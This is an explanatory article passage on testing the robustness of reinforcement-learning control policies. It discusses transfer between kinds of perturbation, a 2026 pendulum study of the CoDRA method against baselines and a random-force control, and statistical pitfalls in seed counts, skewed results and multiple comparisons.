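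All of this evidence comes from games played from images, so it isn't direct evidence about force disturbances. Hopper's policy takes 11 numbers as input, with no brightness or blur to perturb. The result does show that training against one kind of perturbation can reduce robustness to another, so evaluators should check for this in policies trained against force disturbances.

The size of an image change is also a poor guide to how much it harms performance. Chen and colleagues disturbed a robot policy that acts on camera images and language instructions. The strongest blur altered the image by 13% and cut performance to a third, while a brightness change seven times as large barely reduced it.

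### Objects in unexpected places

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, rearranged the scene without altering the sensors or the physics. They used Overcooked, a two-dimensional game in which one policy controls two cooks who prepare and serve soup. Before play began, they placed up to three extra items in the kitchen, such as an onion or a dish on an empty counter. The policy received accurate observations of these items, and all the changes could occur in normal play.

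Their attack uses the policy's gradients to choose the most disruptive items. They compared plain training with RADIAL, with training from varied starting arrangements, and with their own method, Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT). BAT first teaches the policy to act in altered kitchens much as it did in the original one, then continues reinforcement learning from a mixture of altered and unaltered starts. These are mean scores over the six kitchen layouts, calculated from their results:

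| Training | No change | Random items | Chosen items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, with extra training time | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| RADIAL | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starts | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| BAT | 418 | 249 | 164 |

RADIAL had trained only against input changes of at most 1/255. An onion on a counter presumably changes one input from 0 to 1, which is 255 times as much. Still, RADIAL beat plain training under attack in five of the six layouts. Its robustness therefore transferred to some extent, unlike in Korkmaz's sweeps, though the games and the underlying algorithms differ. RADIAL also lowered the undisturbed score by a third, and the two methods that had trained on rearranged kitchens did far better.

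Wang and Liu conclude that existing methods of RADIAL's type are unsuitable for this perturbation. They tested only one such method, a small sample for that conclusion, and they acknowledge that they used only a 2D game. Their result with random items is perhaps the most worrying for anyone who wants to deploy a policy, because the policy with plain training lost 88% of its score to a few misplaced objects that nobody had chosen to cause harm.

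### No policy is robust to everything

A defender of force-trained policies can fairly reply that every policy fails under some perturbation, so a failure outside the training set refutes nothing. The toy example even gives a short proof. Suppose the motor may be wired correctly or backwards, so that the next position is either $x+u$ or $x-u$. The average of these two positions is $x$, so at least one of them is as far from zero as $x$ was. No policy that reads only the current position can bring the point closer in both cases. (A policy with a memory could try the motor and find out which way it runs.)

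A claim of robustness should name the set of perturbations it covers. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2019) does this in its introduction by restricting "robustness" to errors in the transition dynamics. A more complete statement for Hopper might be "robust to horizontal and vertical forces on the foot, up to 5 newtons, which may change at every step". Readers would then know that robustness to sensor noise, delay or a heavier torso is an open question.

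But naming the set does not show whether training made the policy worse outside it. An engineer can adopt a policy trained against force disturbances and deal with the sensors separately if it handles sensor noise as well as a policy trained without disturbances. If it handles noise worse, the engineer needs to know by how much before choosing it.

### A matrix of training kind against test kind

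The layout of the 2020 swap matrix also works for kinds of perturbation, with a row for each kind used in training and a column for each kind used in testing. The numbers below are invented and scaled so that the plain policy's return without disturbances is 100.

| Trained with | No disturbance | New force adversary | Sensor noise | Torso mass × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 100 | 40 | 55 | 60 |
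| Force adversary | 98 | 80 | 45 | 70 |
| Random forces | 99 | 65 | 55 | 69 |
| Sensor adversary | 90 | 50 | 85 | 58 |

Let $\pi_k$ be the policy trained with kind $k$ and $\pi_0$ the plain policy. The gain under test kind $l$ is

$$G_{kl} = J(\pi_k;\,l) - J(\pi_0;\,l)$$

Training against the force adversary gains 40 points on force disturbances and 10 on mass, but loses 10 on sensor noise. Training with random forces gains 9 on mass, so nearly all of the transfer to mass came from being pushed at all rather than from the adversary's learning. Averaging the three disturbed columns would hide the policies' very different weaknesses, since the average is 65 for the policy trained against the force adversary and about 64 for the one trained against the sensor adversary.

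The rows are comparable only if the policies differ in nothing but their training perturbation. Otherwise the effect of a memory or a smoothing penalty, as in ATLA-SA-PPO, could be mistaken for the effect of the training perturbation. Each column should also cover several perturbation strengths, because results at a strength where the plain policy already collapses, as in Korkmaz's table, cannot show that a robust method has made things worse.

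Evaluators should not use the columns for tuning, though they may tune a row on separate conditions of the kind it was trained on. Return alone may not be enough to compare the policies. On a drawer-opening task, Chen and colleagues found that a domain-randomized policy matched the 99.6% performance of SPiDR-PPO, a method trained to respect safety limits. SPiDR-PPO stayed within the limit on joint strain in 84% of episodes, while the domain-randomized policy exceeded it in every episode.

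Filling in the table takes a modest amount of compute if the test perturbations are random or fixed. Five kinds of training with ten seeds each require 50 policies, and the other columns need only more test episodes. Training a new adversary for every policy in every column would add 250 training runs. A compromise that takes less compute is to train new adversaries only for the columns that a paper's claim depends on, and to label the rest as tests against random disturbances.

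## A 2026 pendulum study that removes the training adversary

Lee and Lee's method, CoDRA, scores the adversary by the cost accumulated over an episode divided by the accumulated square of the force the adversary used. The controller lowers this ratio and the adversary raises it, so doubling the force raises the ratio only if the cost more than quadruples.

Lee and Lee's evaluation is small, but it includes a random-disturbance control, which the 2017, 2019 and 2020 studies lacked. It also tests the policies with forces stronger than any the training adversary could apply.

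### Two pendulums and seven training methods

In both tasks, one motor drives a cart along a two-metre rail. In InvertedPendulum the cart balances a single pole, and in InvertedDoublePendulum it balances two links hinged end to end. An episode lasts at most four seconds. Each step of InvertedPendulum costs

$$c = \theta^2 + 0.1\,x^2 + 0.001\,a^2$$

where $\theta$ is the pole's angle from vertical, $x$ is the cart's position and $a$ is the motor command. The double pendulum adds the square of the second angle. Lee and Lee report the sum over the episode, with each step weighted 1% less than the one before.

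The single pendulum's episode continues after a fall, so a pole that lay flat from the first step would accumulate a total penalty of about 156. The double pendulum's episode ends when the tip drops to one metre, with a single penalty of 10.

All seven methods use the algorithm DDPG with the same networks and 100,000 training steps.

| Method | Disturbance during training |
|---|---|
| Plain DDPG | none |
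| Domain randomization | new link masses in every episode (cart and pole masses on the single pendulum) |
| RARL, the 2017 method | a learned sideways force on the pole |
| Replacing adversary (2019) | a learned action replaces the policy's with probability 0.1 |
| Blending adversary (2019) | a learned action makes up a tenth of every command |
| Random force | a sideways force drawn afresh at every step |
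| CoDRA | a learned force with the same channel and bound as RARL's, scored by the ratio |

RARL may have been at a disadvantage because its controller presumably got about half as many updates as CoDRA's in the same number of steps. RARL updates the controller for ten episodes, then the adversary for ten, while CoDRA updates both throughout.

For testing, Lee and Lee remove every learned adversary, so no method's score depends on the opponent it trained with. In the force sweep, they push the pole (the upper link on the double pendulum) with a constant sideways force of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 or 6. The training adversaries could push with at most 2.5 on the single pendulum and 5 on the double, so only the forces of 4 and 6 on the single pendulum and 6 on the double exceed those limits.

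The mass grid applies no force and has 15 combinations of pole and cart mass for the single pendulum and nine combinations of link masses for the double pendulum. Changes in mass are a new kind of perturbation for the force-trained policies, but all the masses lie inside the ranges used for domain randomization.

### Results on the double pendulum

On the double pendulum with forces up to 4, CoDRA appears far more robust than its rivals. Without any force, its cost is 0.08, compared with 0.91 for the best of the other six methods. It never falls at forces up to 2. At force 4 it falls in 8% of episodes, while the five baselines in the main comparison fall in 54 to 100%. CoDRA also has the lowest cost in eight of the nine cells of the mass grid, which might suggest that its training against forces also protects it against wrong masses.

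Results from the remaining conditions on the same robot already weaken that conclusion. The table gives means and standard deviations over 20 seeds. The $t$ value measures the difference relative to the variation between seeds, and negative values favour CoDRA.

| Test | CoDRA | Best other method | $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No force | 0.08 ± 0.09 | random force, 0.91 ± 0.90 | −4.1 |
| Force 2 | 0.62 ± 0.11 | random force, 2.54 ± 1.45 | −5.9 |
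| Force 4 | 2.63 ± 0.74 | RARL, 5.13 ± 1.47 | −6.8 |
| Force 6 | 7.29 ± 1.20 | RARL, 8.01 ± 0.91 | −2.1 |
| Mean over the mass grid | 0.89 ± 0.71 | random force, 1.28 ± 1.16 | −1.3 |
| Lower link × 0.5, upper link × 2 | 6.17 ± 4.07 | replacing adversary, 1.65 ± 1.74 | +4.6 |

At force 6, the only one beyond the training bound, CoDRA's lead over RARL shrinks from 2.50 to 0.72. CoDRA falls in 78% of episodes, compared with 87 to 100% for the main baselines. CoDRA's robustness may not extend far beyond the forces it trained on, or a force of 6 may be too strong for almost any policy. In the second case, the costs would be similar because nearly every episode ends in a fall and incurs the same penalty. Testing a policy trained directly on forces of 6 would help distinguish these explanations.

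In the one mass cell that CoDRA loses, the lower link has half its normal mass and the upper link has twice its normal mass. This cell accounts for about three-quarters of CoDRA's total cost over the grid, while the other eight cells average about 0.23.

The replacing adversary's policy has the lowest cost in that cell, and Lee and Lee describe its cost as nearly flat across the grid. Its average cost is higher than CoDRA's, but its worst-cell cost is probably much lower. An engineer who doesn't know how the real robot's mass is distributed might sensibly prefer this policy.

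### Results on the single pendulum

On InvertedPendulum, RARL has the lowest cost in two of the three measures that Lee and Lee summarise, and domain randomization has the lowest in the third. CoDRA does not come first in any of them.

| Method | No force | Force 6 | Worst mass cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DDPG | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Domain randomization | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
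| Replacing adversary | 4.24 | 43.33 | 20.28 |
| Blending adversary | 8.17 | 34.66 | 28.73 |
| Random force | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| CoDRA | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

RARL's two wins are weak evidence of a benefit. At force 6 it beats plain training by 0.28, but the standard error of its mean is about 4.3. Training against a force adversary therefore brought no measurable benefit, even against a force on the same pole. In the worst mass cell, RARL's cost is higher than plain training's, so the study shows no sign of the transfer from forces to masses that Pinto and colleagues reported in 2017.

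Domain randomization performs best on the masses it trained with but worst at force 6. In contrast, Glossop and colleagues found that it helped greatly against forces on their cart-pole. The two studies used different training algorithms and test forces, but their disagreement is a good reason not to assume that robustness to varied masses will carry over to forces, even on a robot this simple.

The two 2019 methods perform badly even without disturbances, with costs about 7 and 13 times that of plain training. Lee and Lee kept $\alpha$ at 0.1, the Hopper setting. With that setting, the replacing adversary had performed worse than its baseline on InvertedPendulum in 2019.

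The last column gives each method's highest cost in any cell, so its entries may come from different robots. CoDRA's highest cost is 16.67, with the lightest pole and the heaviest cart. Plain training has a lower cost on that robot, 10.44, but reaches 19.40 in another cell, so CoDRA has the better worst case.

Lee and Lee suggest that the ratio matters most where an unrestrained adversary would keep knocking the robot into falls it cannot recover from. That could explain why CoDRA helps on the double pendulum and not on the single one. But RARL, whose adversary is unrestrained, was still the best baseline on the double pendulum at forces 4 and 6. The tasks also differ in the number of links, the adversary's bound, the motor's strength and what happens after a fall. Running the double pendulum without early termination would test the last of these differences.

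### The random-force control

Lee and Lee use the random-force policy to test whether the force has to be learned. During training, this policy receives a sideways push on the same body that the learned adversaries push. The force is drawn at every step from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3.

On the double pendulum, much of CoDRA's improvement over plain training does not require a learned adversary. With no force applied at test, the cost is about 2.4 after plain training, 0.91 after random-force training and 0.08 after CoDRA, so random forces achieve nearly two-thirds of CoDRA's reduction. Random-force training also beats all the other baselines, including RARL, at every force up to 2 and in eight of the nine mass cells. If CoDRA had been compared only with plain training, the whole reduction would have appeared to come from its adversary.

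CoDRA still clearly beats the control under force. Its advantage on changed masses is less certain, with a grid mean of 0.89 against 1.28. On the single pendulum, the random-forces method did much worse with changed masses and had the highest worst-cell cost of any method.

These comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of learning, because the random forces differ from the adversary's in other ways, including strength. Lee and Lee draw the random forces from the same bell curve on both tasks, although the adversary's limit is 2.5 on the single pendulum and 5 on the double. About 40% of the random pushes on the single pendulum exceed the adversary's limit, compared with about 10% on the double. The control's poor results on the single pendulum may therefore come from training with forces that were too strong.

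The other difference is how long each push lasts. As in the wind example, pushes that change at every step mostly cancel out. On the single pendulum, the average of 25 pushes, one second's worth, has a standard deviation of only 0.6. The force sweep then tests the policies with a constant push. A control with one constant force per episode, drawn from within the adversary's bound, would avoid both problems.

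### What 20 seeds can establish

Each double-pendulum score averages 50 episodes for each of 20 policies. Every episode starts within 0.01 of the same state, and the test force is constant, so a given policy will probably behave much the same each time. The useful sample size for judging a training method is therefore 20, the number of policies. Treating all 1,000 episodes as independent could make the standard error up to seven times too small.

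Lee and Lee compare the methods with Welch's t-statistic, which divides the difference between two means by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar x_1-\bar x_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1+s_2^2/n_2}}$$

Here $\bar x$ is a method's mean over its seeds, $s$ its standard deviation and $n$ its number of seeds. Unlike the ordinary t-test, Welch's version does not assume that both methods vary equally between seeds. For CoDRA and RARL at force 6, it gives

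$$t = \frac{7.29-8.01}{\sqrt{(1.20^2+0.91^2)/20}} = \frac{-0.72}{0.337} \approx -2.1$$

With 20 seeds per method, a value above 2 or below −2 would occur by chance about one time in 20 if the methods were equally good on average.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommend reporting an interval of differences compatible with the data instead of reducing a comparison to "significant" or "not significant". For force 6, a 95% interval based on Welch's formula runs from about 0.04 to 1.4 in CoDRA's favour. For the mean over the mass grid, where $t$ is −1.3, the interval runs from 1.0 in CoDRA's favour to 0.2 in favour of random forces, so the methods may be equally good there, or CoDRA may be much better.

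More seeds would help to settle this. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, simulated how often Welch's test detects a real difference. With 20 seeds per method and bell-shaped results, it detects a difference of one standard deviation 86% of the time and a difference of half a standard deviation 34% of the time. The observed difference on the mass grid is about 0.4 standard deviations, so Lee and Lee's experiment would probably miss a true difference of that size. Colas and colleagues estimate that reliably detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes about 100 seeds.

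Lee and Lee used 20 seeds and published standard deviations, which is good practice by the standards of deep reinforcement learning. Agarwal and colleagues found that 3 to 10 runs were typical in the field. When they re-examined methods that learn control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, most did not consistently rank above the methods they were said to improve on.

### Failed seeds and chance winners

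A mean and standard deviation can still hide a few complete failures. CoDRA's cost on the undisturbed single pendulum is 1.91 ± 3.92, and a cost cannot be negative, so the costs across seeds cannot follow a bell curve. If 18 seeds had a cost of 0.6 and two had a cost of 13.7, the mean would be 1.91 and the standard deviation about 4.0. CoDRA would then match plain training in 18 of 20 runs and fail badly in the other two. The published figures do not show whether this happened, but a plot of the 20 individual costs would.

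Such patterns are common. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two standard algorithms with 100 seeds on each of 59 control tasks. In about two-thirds of cases, the results were demonstrably not bell-shaped. On one pendulum task, 30% of runs failed, and all the failed runs fell more than one standard deviation from the mean. The study measured average return during training, not the return of a frozen policy, but the summary statistics have the same weakness in both cases. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the 5th and 95th percentiles over seeds. With only 20 seeds, each percentile depends on one or two runs, so it makes sense to show every run.

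Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean over runs, which makes comparisons between methods more stable because a few extreme runs do not affect it. In the example with two failed seeds, however, the interquartile mean cost would be 0.6, and a reader interested in robustness would not learn of the failures.

Skewed results also raise the false-alarm rate above the nominal 5%. In simulations by Colas and colleagues (2019), Welch's test gave a false alarm about 10% of the time when one of the two distributions was strongly skewed. In *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer ran identical DDPG code on HalfCheetah in two batches of five seeds, and Welch's test falsely found a significant difference between the batches (p = 0.031).

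The risk grows with the number of comparisons. Lee and Lee tested each policy under 36 distinct conditions over the two tasks, which allows 216 comparisons between CoDRA and a baseline. If all the methods were equally good, about 11 of these would still pass the 5% threshold by chance. Anyone who searched the heatmaps for the best-looking cells would probably find some of these false positives.

A simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Lee and Lee's table of t-statistics contains ten comparisons with the best baseline, so the threshold becomes 0.5%, or a $t$ of about 3. CoDRA's leads on the double pendulum at forces 0, 2 and 4 remain significant, as does its loss in the corner of the mass grid, but its lead at force 6 does not. Lee and Lee say that their threshold includes no such correction, and they call the force-6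 result marginal.

Counting the cells that a method wins cannot replace this, because the same 20 policies appear in every cell, so a method with a lucky set of seeds can win eight neighbouring cells at once. Lee and Lee avoid this problem when they compare grid means by first averaging each policy's results over the grid, which leaves one number per seed.

### Forces and robots outside the test

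Lee and Lee state that the force sweep is "not a worst-case evaluation", since the force is fixed and does not respond to the policy. They did not train new adversaries against the finished policies. A push that changes direction just as the cart corrects for it could make a policy fail even if it withstands a steady push of the same strength. A larger sample of the same fixed forces would not have shown how the policies handle such disturbances.

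The reported sweep lists only forces from 0 to 6, with none in the opposite direction. Like policy A in the earlier example of a point on a line, a pendulum policy could have learned to resist pushes from one side only. Repeating the sweep with the signs reversed would reveal this and take very little extra work.

Lee and Lee also never combine a force with a changed mass. CoDRA does worst on the double pendulum when the upper link is heavy and the lower one light, and the effect of a sideways push would be most interesting to know there.

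Both robots have a single motor, and their policies take only four and six numbers as input. Neither robot has feet that can slip or several joints to coordinate. For future work, Lee and Lee suggest testing larger robots and finding out why CoDRA's advantage appears only on the task that ends at a fall.
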